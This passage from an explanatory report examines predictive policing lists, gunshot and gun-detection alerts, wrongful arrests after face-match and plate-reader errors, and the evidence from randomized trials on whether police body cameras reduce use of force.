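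The programme then grew far beyond the pilot. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The software now scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, and many scores were low, so having a score didn't mean the police had judged someone dangerous. The fifth version used age at latest arrest, shootings and assaults suffered, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and the trend in a person's involvement in crime. Although the list was meant partly to protect people, it left out anyone who had been shot but never arrested, because the police had no identification number for victims.

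The Inspector General found the scores unreliable. Police didn't update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person's score stayed the same whether he stayed out of trouble or was arrested again. The models also treated an arrest as proof of a crime, even if prosecutors had dropped the charge or a court had acquitted the person.

Officers misunderstood the scores too. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records identified only 16% as confirmed gang members. Every officer could look up the scores, which began to appear in arrest reports in March 2015. Department staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff did. Prosecutors sometimes received scores with case records, and emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a shooting victim had one.

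District commanders could use a person's score as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. The score could also lead to a "custom notification", which was supposed to connect people with social services but could expose them to harsher charges if police arrested them again. The department had spent years and $3.8 million in federal grants on the models, yet neither it nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

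### Los Angeles, Pasco County and London

Other police forces built their lists differently, but all of them made it easier to get on a list than off it.

| List | Who was on it | Evidence | Consequence | Way off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2012–19 | 426 people in the pilot, later everyone recently arrested | Arrests, victimization, associates | Police contact, tougher prosecution, some referrals to services | A new calculation, with none for over two years |
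| Los Angeles, 2011–18 | 637 people in the database | Points for arrests, gang label, parole and police contacts | Bulletins to officers, checks, some warning letters | Going into custody; no other clear rule |
| Pasco County, 2011–22 | Almost 1,000 people in five years | Arrests, suspicion and analysts' judgment | Repeated home visits, fines, arrests | Quarterly review by the sheriff's office |
| London, 2012–24 | About 3,800 people in 2017 | Violence records and police intelligence about gangs | Police attention, details shared with other agencies | Police review |

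LASER selected people much less precisely than its designers suggested when they compared it to surgery that would "extract" violent offenders from a neighbourhood. Of eight police areas that the Los Angeles Inspector General's staff visited, five took informal suggestions from officers and two didn't use LASER's points at all. The database included 112 people with zero points. Among the 255 people with a detailed breakdown, 44% had one arrest for violence or none. Some may have had older arrests, since the 2017 rules counted only two years, but the figure still fits poorly with a list of the city's most active violent offenders.

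The review also found less police pressure than critics feared. Nearly 30% of people in the database had no recorded follow-up, and when officers tried to find someone for a check, they failed about 70% of the time. The Inspector General could link only one complaint and one use of force to the list. But it was unclear from the records whether the list had led to many of the stops and arrests, so the real number of consequences could be higher.

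Supporters pointed to the Newton area, where LASER began and homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But the company that reported this drop had helped design the programme, and LASER also sent extra patrols to violent streets, so the drop can't be credited to the list. The department suspended the list in August 2018, and its chief decided to scrap it the following April, according to Police Magazine (2019).

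Police in Pasco County energetically pursued people on a list drawn from computed scores. In *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation, McGrory and Bedi (2020) describe a formula that gave people points for being suspects and for arrests, even when prosecutors dropped the charges. It also raised the score of anyone who appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders" from the results. At least one in ten of the people targeted was under 18.

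Deputies made more than 12,500 checks in five years. They went to 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki's home at least 21 times in about four months. His only charges at the time were for sneaking into carports and stealing motorized bicycles, and he already had a probation officer. The sheriff's office said he was in a gang, which he denied. Families were fined for missing house numbers and long grass, and one mother had to pay $2,500 for keeping five chickens. A former corporal said his captain had told him to make the visits unpleasant enough that people would move away. He was suing the sheriff's office, but an email obtained by the plaintiffs' lawyers in another case supports his account. In it, a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison" (Wilson, 2024, *Case Closed*).

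The sheriff's office defended the programme as objective, saying it looked only at criminal history. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, it credits the programme with a 36% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019, including a 74% fall in home burglaries. But property crime fell at similar rates across the region. The sheriff replied that neighbouring forces used the same approach, but when reporters asked them, only one said it identified and checked on prolific offenders. Two parents told McGrory and Bedi that they were struggling with their children and appreciated the help from the visits.

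Getting off the list could take a long time. Dalanea Taylor had been arrested 14 times before she turned 17. Nine months after she left prison, she had not been arrested again, but deputies said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years".

Taylor and three parents of listed people sued in 2021. In *Dalanea Taylor, et al. v. Chris Nocco* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the written policies were not unconstitutional in themselves, but left a trial to decide whether deputies had violated the plaintiffs' rights. The trial never took place. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the plaintiffs received $105,000 and the sheriff promised not to bring the programme back. The agreement states that the checks went beyond the ordinary permission anyone has to knock on a door and interfered with family relationships.

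Wilson, writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers, calls this an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. The agreement's wording comes close to one, but the sheriff also denied liability in it, and no court ruled that such lists are illegal. The sheriff's office had already replaced the list in January 2023 with one of "focused offenders", which has no scoring formula. Deputies can still check on people, though not at random, so removing the algorithm didn't end the practice that had done the harm.

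After the 2011 riots, London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix, which graded people red, amber or green according to the violence police expected from them. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% of the people on it were Black, compared with 27% of the people police held responsible for serious youth violence. The same year, Britain's data protection regulator found that the Matrix didn't clearly separate victims from offenders, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people who had officially come off it. In 2022, the police settled a legal challenge by accepting that they had operated the Matrix unlawfully and agreeing to remove more than 1,000 people they rated low-risk. They replaced it in 2024.

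### Offering a job instead of a visit

The case for predicting who will be shot is strongest when the prediction leads to help. Saunders and colleagues point out that false positives matter much less when the response is harmless and cheap. A job offer does no harm to a man who would never have been shot, but repeated police visits to his home may harm him a great deal.

Chicago's READI programme offered 18 months of paid work with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of the programme with 2,456 men. An algorithm picked some of the men, and people who knew them, including outreach workers, referred others.

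Both methods found men at very high risk of violence. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months. Most of the men were still not shot, so a programme like this has to be worth offering to many people who would have escaped violence anyway. Persuading men to take part is also difficult, and 55% of those offered a place started the programme.

READI did not significantly reduce the trial's main outcome, an index combining three measures of serious violence. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65%, but after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the programme returned between $4 and $18 for every dollar spent. That estimate depends on the high cost of the shootings the programme appeared to prevent, so it isn't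 separate evidence that the programme prevented them.

The men referred by outreach workers did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims of these crimes 43% less often. Both results remained significant after correction, and the researchers had planned to examine this group before they saw the data. The finding still needs to be replicated, because the trial as a whole missed its main target.

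Within that group, the gains were concentrated among men the algorithm also rated as high-risk. Outreach workers may know who is ready to change or caught up in a current dispute, while the algorithm can compare thousands of records. A city could use both without giving the police a list. Outreach workers would suggest people, the algorithm would help decide whom to approach first, and anyone could turn the offer down.

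## What do police do when an alert arrives, and who bears the errors?

In Chicago, gunshot alerts seldom led directly to a recorded stop, but some officers treated frequent alerts in a neighbourhood as a reason to stop or search people there. Elsewhere, police have held innocent people at gunpoint or jailed them after automated systems made errors that a simple check would have exposed.

### From the alert to the stop

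Chicago's police rules warned officers responding to a gunshot alert that one or more shooters might still be at the scene. Officers therefore had reason to expect an armed person, but they couldn't get a description of a suspect from the alert.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General compared the city's 50,176 alerts from 2020 and early 2021 with the reports that officers must file after stopping someone. Only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, matched at least one stop report. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts, including seven people after a single alert.

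| What officers recorded | Alerts | Share of the 1,056 alerts with a recorded stop |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pat-down | 825 | 78% |
| At least one search | 342 | 32% |
| At least one arrest | 244 | 23% |
| At least one gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

Officers who stopped someone after an alert usually patted somebody down and usually found no gun. Some stops had the result supporters hope for. In one, officers on their way to an alert pulled over a speeding car and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. In another stop, officers responding to a report of a single shot stopped a man walking out from beside a building. He had a bulge in his back pocket, which was an open can of beer, and they arrested him for drugs.

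The 2.1% figure is probably too low, because officers sometimes filed a stop under a different event number from the alert. The Inspector General searched the written accounts for mentions of ShotSpotter and found another 1,366 stop reports, covering 917 events. Even if each of those events was a response to a separate alert, the share would rise only to about 4%. Neither count includes stops that officers never wrote up.

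Researchers could check police files against radio recordings by searching the recordings for stops missing from the files, though officers don't announce every stop over the radio. In *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis*, Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues (2026) transcribed more than 14 million police radio transmissions from 34 US cities. Officers' mentions of ShotSpotter clearly distinguished cities that had the system from those that didn't.

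A correct alert can also end badly. One night in March 2021, ShotSpotter and a 911 caller both reported shots in Chicago. An officer chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo into an alley, where Toledo threw a gun behind a fence and was raising his hands when the officer killed him, less than a second after he had been holding the gun. VerBruggen argues, fairly, that the technology only provides information and doesn't determine how police respond. The 911 call alone would probably have brought officers to the scene.

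### When a neighbourhood's alerts become grounds for suspicion

The Inspector General's staff read a sample of 72 of the unmatched stop reports. In 10 of them, officers weren't responding to a particular alert but cited the area's frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone or for what they did next. If the sample is typical, officers cited frequent alerts this way in about 190 of all 1,366 unmatched reports, although such a small sample allows only a rough estimate.

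One officer described patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" before approaching a car parked too far from the kerb. The passenger had adjusted his waistband, leaned forward and trembled. The officer patted him down and found no weapon. In another case, a man swore at passing officers and gave them the middle finger. They noticed something heavy in his pocket, cited the many alerts nearby, and searched him without finding a gun. Only one of the ten stops is known to have led to an arrest, that of a man who ran from officers and dropped a gun as he jumped a fence.

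The number of alerts in an area is weak evidence about any one person there. Police never confirm most alerts as gunfire, so fireworks can add to a street's reputation for shootings. A street without sensors has no alerts, however much shooting there is. Even where gunfire is common, that fact applies equally to every resident and doesn't identify who is carrying a gun. Confirmed shootings would be a better measure of an area's danger, but they have the same limitation.

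*Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether alerts lead to more stops and arrests than ordinary calls do, and whether the effect differs by race. The study used a Knox test, which counts how often two kinds of event happen close together in place and time, and compares the count with what chance would produce. In Chicago, stops and arrests clustered around both gunshot alerts and residents' calls about gunfire. The pattern was similar across racial groups in most comparisons, and the few differences pointed in no consistent direction.

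Piza and colleagues conclude that gunshot detection may not add to the racial disparities that already result from the police response to gunfire. This is good evidence against the claim that officers treat people more unequally after an alert than after a 911 call. But a city that installs sensors sends police to many more reports of gunfire. According to VerBruggen, only about a quarter of Chicago's alerts in 2024 had a matching 911 call. If the extra alerts come mostly from Black and Latino neighbourhoods, residents there will face more armed responses even if each response is no more biased than before.

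### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert to search security camera footage for guns. When the software detects a likely gun, Omnilert's staff review the detection before alerting the school system. The school system's safety staff then either confirm the threat and notify police or cancel the alert.

On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who was eating crisps with friends after football practice. School officials gave this timeline, which The Baltimore Banner published in its account of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education:

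| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the school system an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrived |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pointed guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found only the crisp packet. According to a later lawsuit, they also handcuffed and searched his three friends.

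The investigators found that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, not the packet alone. His hand was near his hip, with something sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. The company blamed the way the packet was lit and other problems with the image. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

Omnilert's reviewer missed the mistake, but the school system's safety staff caught it within two minutes. The cancellation was poorly communicated. It went out as a separate text message, and the original alert stayed on the principal's phone. The principal opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image, which the investigators found could make someone using a phone overlook the cancellation message. Administrators were supposed to work directly with the central safety staff, but the principal then went to the school's police officer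 instead.

Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Having more recipients could put the students at greater risk, because any recipient who missed the cancellation could still act on the original alert. The investigators recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year, and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system said it had trained principals before switching the software on, but it gave the investigators no attendance records.

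The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. *Omnilert*, an account of the case by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending anyone. These changes could have stopped the response even though the principal had missed the text.

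The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false. The investigators' finding was narrower, according to *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) in Newsweek. Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on required police. Of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than 4 would need a police response. Some of the other alerts were for replica guns or objects worth checking, so they weren't all mistakes. Still, an alert that reaches a school probably doesn't call for armed officers.

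These systems find some guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where one system identified six real firearms. But Omnilert faces a lawsuit in which a student wounded in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 alleges that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. Raising the detection threshold could make the software miss more guns. Better handling of canceled alerts would protect students from false alarms without that risk.

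### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Vendors and police often respond to concerns about false alerts by promising that a person will check each alert. At Kenwood, one reviewer missed the error, but later reviewers caught it. Experiments help explain when such checks fail.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid, which they knew was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed it.

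A human's judgment can also sway reviewers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some pairs came labeled "same person" or "different people." Ratings shifted toward the label, whether volunteers thought a computer or a person had supplied it. Volunteers were no worse at telling matching pairs from different ones, but a "same person" label made them more willing to accept a pair as a match.

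A second reviewer adds more protection if they see the image before they learn what the software or a colleague concluded. Suppose software produces 100 false alerts, and each of two reviewers can spot 80% of them. If they judge independently, about 4 false alerts get past both. If the second reviewer simply accepts the first one's decision, 20 get through. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these two cases.

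Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to miss real threats. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A vendor could measure how often its reviewers miss guns or flag harmless objects by regularly slipping test images of both into their work.

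The volunteers in these experiments weren't police officers and had much less at stake, so the exact error rates don't apply to police work. The experiments do show that a system can't be assumed safe just because a person reviews its output. The relevant figure is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch under normal working conditions.

### Face matches and misread number plates

Police also use facial recognition after a crime. They submit a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and the software returns photographs of people who look similar. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry image of the thief to Williams's old driving licence photograph. The match report carried a warning that it was only a lead and did not justify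 an arrest.

Detectives then showed a set of photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but hadn't seen the theft in person. She picked Williams. Her choice added very little to the evidence because it confirmed only that he resembled the thief. The software had searched a huge collection of photographs for similar faces, so even an innocent man it selected was likely to resemble the thief.

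Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking. The software had matched her to an old police photograph, and the victim then picked her out of a set of pictures. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim hadn't described a pregnant woman. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime, such as a phone record that places the suspect at the scene.

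Automatic number plate readers check the plates of passing cars against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. In 2009, a reader in San Francisco mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's plate. Officers stopped her at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. The plate on the list belonged to a grey truck, while Green was driving a dark red Lexus. Reading her plate or checking the make of her car would have revealed the mistake.

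In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police made Brittney Gilliam and four girls in her family lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. Gilliam's car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. The plate reader had read the number correctly, but the officers failed to check the state and type of vehicle. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million.

Williams, Woodruff, Green and Gilliam are all Black, as are most of the people in publicly known US cases of wrongful arrest after a face match. These cases can't be used to estimate how often the technology leads to wrongful arrests, because police departments rarely publish how many searches they run or what the searches led to. The cases do show which checks would have prevented the harm, and most of those would have taken a few minutes.

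### Who lives under the sensors

In early 2024, somebody leaked the locations of more than 25,000 ShotSpotter sensors to Wired. As VerBruggen recounts, the magazine found that nearly 70% of people living in small census areas with a sensor were Black or Latino. Critics see this as evidence that the technology is racially biased.

Supporters reply that cities put sensors where people get shot. Between 2018 and 2023, Black Americans died in gun homicides at 13 times the rate of white Americans, so a city that considered only shootings would still put many of its sensors in Black neighbourhoods. VerBruggen mapped gun violence, sensors and population in Chicago, New York and Miami, and found that the sensors closely followed the violence. The New York City Comptroller, otherwise a critic of the system, also found that police generally put sensors in the areas with the most confirmed shootings.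 VerBruggen calls his maps illustrative, because the areas that sensors cover don't line up exactly with census boundaries, and police probably used other boundaries and crime data to place them. The maps also show that Black population share overlaps with both the shootings and the sensors. A stronger test of whether shootings or race explains the placement would compare neighbourhoods with similar numbers of shootings but different racial make-ups.

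The evidence so far suggests that gun violence explains most of the placement. But even when an area is chosen for fair reasons, its residents still live with the false alerts. In Chicago, two South Side police districts received 11,903 alerts in 17 months, or about 23 a day between them. Residents there stood to gain the most if the alerts worked, but they also faced the most armed responses to false ones.

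Many of those residents want the technology anyway. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,108 Chicago adults. Black and Latino respondents were more supportive than white respondents and less worried about unintended consequences. People on the South and West Sides, the only parts of the city that had the old system, were also more supportive and less worried. In November, nearly 72% of voters backed a measure urging the mayor to replace it.

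The same poll found plenty of concern across the city:

| A new gunshot detection system is likely to | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Help police respond faster to gun violence | 69% |
| Send police to incidents where nobody fired a gun | 59% |
| Reduce gun crime | 52% |
| Increase unjustified arrests | 52% |

The poll measures what people expect, and research on earlier systems gives little support for the expected fall in gun crime. But the poll is evidence against critics who say that the neighbourhoods with the sensors oppose them. People can also want a faster response to gunfire while expecting police to arrest some of the wrong people.

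The Maryland investigators also looked into bias and concluded that Omnilert's software showed none because it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. But software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes with some groups, for example if it has more trouble telling a dark object from a dark-skinned hand. Comparing false alarms by race would test this. Allen's grandfather raised a different possibility when he asked whether the principal would have contacted police if the students had been white, a question that an audit of the software couldn't answer.

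### What an alert can justify in court

Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), US police may briefly stop a person if they have reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the person is involved in a crime. To pat someone down, officers also need reason to think the person is armed and dangerous. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area isn't enough by itself to justify a stop, but that officers may consider it along with other facts. Chicago officers who cited frequent alerts were therefore making a kind of argument that courts allow, provided they also had specific grounds to suspect the person.

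An alert about particular gunfire is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't identify anyone. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court reviewed a stop in Peoria, Illinois. Police had received a ShotSpotter alert and 911 calls before dawn, and an officer arriving minutes later stopped the only car he saw leaving the area. The court upheld the stop based on these facts combined, though the majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough. The dissenting judge thought that even the combined facts were too weak.

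A camera alert does point to someone, so its reliability matters more. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. The Supreme Court ruled that the tip didn't justify searching him, because police had no way to judge whether the caller was reliable. An image from a school camera is easier to check than an anonymous tip. At Kenwood, staff had checked the image and found no gun, which makes a search based on the original alert harder to defend.

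In Green's case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury should decide whether San Francisco police had acted reasonably when nobody confirmed the plate. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a county computer still listed a warrant that was no longer valid. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun found on him because the error was careless but isolated. *Herring* doesn't decide the Kenwood students' case, since they are seeking damages, but it shows that evidence found through such an error can sometimes be used in a criminal trial.

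In a Chicago murder case against Michael Williams, the defence asked for a hearing on whether ShotSpotter was reliable enough to use as evidence at trial. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2021, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail, so the court did not rule on the technology.

Judges mostly review stops in which police found something. Rickmon had a gun, and his lawyers challenged the stop to keep the gun out of evidence. Officers reported finding no gun after about 86% of the Chicago alerts with a recorded stop. Most people police stop and release have no criminal case in which to challenge the stop, so a judge will seldom examine it unless they sue, as the Kenwood students did.

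## Do body cameras change how police behave?

Body cameras have not consistently reduced police use of force, though reformers hoped they would restrain officers even in the many encounters that no judge reviews. Officers with cameras used much less force in some trials, but about as much as before, or more, in others. The best pooled estimate is a 7% reduction in force, with a margin of error that includes zero. Complaints against officers fall more consistently, but people may complain less for reasons other than better treatment.

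### What a camera needs to change behaviour

People tend to follow rules more closely when they know that someone is watching and may punish them. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a research review published by the Campbell Collaboration, describes how this might work with police. A camera may make officers more conscious of their own conduct and convince them that misconduct is riskier. Civilians may also calm down if they know they are on camera, which gives officers less reason to use force.

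Body cameras create a real threat of punishment only if they are on, someone reviews the footage, and misconduct has consequences. Police often don't meet these conditions. *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* (Cain, 2026) cites an official audit in Victoria, Australia, where officers failed to switch on their cameras in nearly 18% of the incidents that required it. Police also control who sees the footage. In neighbouring New South Wales, police had body-camera and police-station footage that appeared to show an assault by police on a man named Brad Kellson, but they cleared the officer of using excessive force.

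A camera can calm civilians only if they notice it. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most civilians couldn't remember whether the officer they met had worn one. This makes it less likely that cameras work mainly by calming civilians.

Body cameras could also increase the use of force. Brookings' *Do body-worn cameras improve police behavior?* suggests that some officers hold back in borderline situations because they fear being accused of misconduct. These officers may use force more readily if they expect the footage to support them. Only trials can show whether this effect is larger than any restraint the cameras produce.

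### From Rialto to Santa Catarina

The main trials produced very different results:

| Trial | What researchers randomized | Size | Police use of force with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto, California | Shifts | 988 shifts | About half as much |
| Sites in several countries | Shifts | 10 trials | No overall reduction |
| Las Vegas | Volunteer officers | More than 400 officers | Lower |
| Phoenix | Officers | 436 officers | Higher |
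| Washington, DC | Officers | 2,224 officers | No clear difference |
| Santa Catarina, Brazil | Officers, plus days without cameras | 445 officers | 61% lower |

A year-long trial in Rialto that began in 2012 did much to make body cameras popular. Researchers assigned cameras to some shifts at random, and officers on those shifts had to record all their contacts with the public. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reports that force was about twice as likely on shifts without cameras.

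Rialto is a small city, and its police used force only 25 times during the trial, 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them. If cameras made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Complaints fell from 0.7 to 0.07 per 1,000 contacts between the period before the trial and the trial year. That comparison wasn't randomized, so it doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall.

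*Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016), by Barak Ariel and colleagues, combines ten further trials. On average, cameras didn't reduce force, and officers who wore them suffered more assaults. Results varied widely between sites, which Ariel's team traced to how much freedom officers had over recording. Where officers followed the rule to record every encounter, they used 37% less force on camera shifts than on other shifts, but where they decided for themselves when to record, they used 71% more.

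These figures suggest that strict recording rules matter, but strictness was not randomly assigned. A department whose officers follow recording rules may also supervise its officers more closely in other ways. Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider set of studies and consider it worth testing.

The best recent evidence that cameras restrain police comes from a 2018 trial in Santa Catarina, described in *Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 150 of 445 officers to wear cameras for about three months. Officers reported using force in 0.26% of calls attended by at least one of these 150 officers and 0.69% of calls attended by none of them.

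On two randomly chosen days each week, the officers in the camera group worked without their cameras. On those days, their calls involved no less force than other officers' calls. This fits the theory well, because the officers showed more restraint only when they wore cameras.

Officers' reporting also improved. The share of calls with no description of what had happened fell from 47% to about 45%. Reports of domestic violence rose from 1.6% of calls to about 2.8%, probably because officers wrote up cases they would otherwise have left out. Some of the improvement continued on the days without cameras.

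The 61% fall in force is uncertain because force was so rare that the estimate depends on roughly 60 calls in which officers used it. Officers also reported their own use of force. Cameras would probably make those reports more honest, which would make the measured fall smaller than the real one. Larger teams were more likely to include an officer with a camera, so the researchers adjusted for team size. Among calls with two officers, force was still lower with a camera, but the estimate was less precise.

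### What the Washington trial rules out

Washington's trial was much larger, and officers there did use their cameras. Officers in the camera group uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 in the control group. Yet officers with cameras reported slightly more force. *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program*, a summary by the city government's research group, The Lab @ DC, puts the difference at 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers. The data are consistent with anything from 97 fewer to 244 more.

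Officers without cameras reported 807 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, so the range runs from 12% less force to 30% more. The figures that Yokum and colleagues published allow the same calculation for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Yearly rate per 1,000 officers without cameras | Estimated change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All force | 807 | 9% more | 12% less to 30% more |
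| Force at night | 475 | 7% less | 34% less to 20% more |
| Serious force | 36 | 38% more | 38% less to 114% more |
| Complaints | 280 | 20% more | 9% fewer to 49% more |

The trial shows that giving a Washington officer a camera didn't halve that officer's use of force, the size of the drop seen in Rialto. But it doesn't rule out a 10% reduction, which would mean about 80 fewer uses of force a year per 1,000 officers. It provides very little evidence about serious force, which includes shootings, baton strikes and injuries that need hospital treatment. The trial would probably have missed a one-third reduction in serious force, or even a doubling.

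These ranges allow for chance but not for spillover from officers with cameras to those without. Suppose cameras halve force wherever they are present, and a camera is already present at half of the encounters in which control-group officers would use force. If each group would have used force 100 times without any cameras, the control group would use it 75 times and the camera group 50 times. The trial would show a fall of a third, well outside the 12% limit.

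Cameras would have to be present at about 86% of those control-group encounters to hide a halving. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that a third of all calls drew only officers without cameras, even if calls involving force more often drew officers both with and without them. A smaller effect is easier to hide. If cameras were present at half of the control group's encounters, a true reduction of 21% would look like 12%. Spillover could therefore hide a worthwhile benefit, but probably not one as large as Rialto's.

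Washington may also have had less room to improve. A Brookings article, whose author also worked for The Lab @ DC, points out that the city's police committed to reducing force after a federal investigation that began in 1999. Officers may also have already behaved as if they were being filmed, because phones and security cameras are so common. Yokum and colleagues tested this by examining force used at night, when other cameras are less likely to capture an encounter. They found no clear effect, but the wide range in the table makes this a weak test.

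### Pooling the studies

Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies, most of them from the United States:

| Outcome | Pooled change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of force | 7% lower | 20% lower to 8% higher |
| Complaints against officers | 17% lower | 30% lower to 1% lower |
| Arrests | 4% lower | 13% lower to 6% higher |
| Activity that officers start themselves | 4% higher | 5% lower to 14% higher |
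| Assaults on officers or resistance | 16% higher | 5% lower to 41% higher |

Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant here. The figures also give little support to the common fear among police leaders that officers on camera would avoid proactive work such as traffic stops.

A newer synthesis changes these findings only slightly. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 US studies of police reforms, ten of which evaluated cameras. Officers under a reform used 11% less force, with a range from 25% less to 5% more. The estimate covers several kinds of reform, not just cameras, and some of the same trials are in the Campbell review, so only part of the evidence is new.

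Jefferys and colleagues also estimated how a future reform might affect police use of force. The plausible range was from 35% less force to 22% more, so a police chief who buys cameras can't count on getting the average result.

*Body‐worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion* (Headley, Baker and Kang, 2025) studied arrests in 697 US police agencies between 2008 and 2019. It compared changes in agencies that adopted cameras with changes over the same period in agencies that had not yet adopted them. Arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5% after adoption, while arrests of white people didn't change significantly. The fall was clearest for alcohol-related offences, according to a summary of the study in Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice*. Officers have more choice about whether to make an arrest for these offences than for serious crimes.

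That is what we would expect if cameras make officers more careful with minor arrests. But agencies chose when to adopt cameras, and many adopted them during the protests after police killed Michael Brown in 2014. Agencies may have changed their training or arrest policies at the same time, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the cameras.

Critics such as FWD.us, a US advocacy group, also note that police killed 1,028 people in 2014 and 1,314 in 2025, although cameras became standard in large departments over those years. These figures are good evidence that cameras alone didn't solve the problem. But they aren't enough to tell whether cameras made it better or worse, because nobody knows how many people police would have killed without them.

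### Why the trials disagree

Barbosa and colleagues think that research design explains much of the disagreement. To test this, they analysed their Brazilian data again as if they had run other kinds of trial:

| Comparison | Estimated fall in force |
|---|---|
| Calls with and without a camera officer | 61% |
| Officers with and without cameras | 27% |
| Days with and without cameras | 16%, not statistically significant |

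The fall from 61% to 27% is good evidence that spillover can hide a large effect when researchers compare officers. It supports the objection to Washington's trial, though the amount of spillover in the two places may differ.

The comparison of days is less convincing. On days when the camera group wore its cameras, about 58% of calls had a camera present. If a camera cuts force by 61% on those calls and has no effect on other calls, force should have been about 35% lower on those days, but the estimated drop was only 16%. The gap could be due to chance, since there were few days without cameras, or the 61% figure could be too high.

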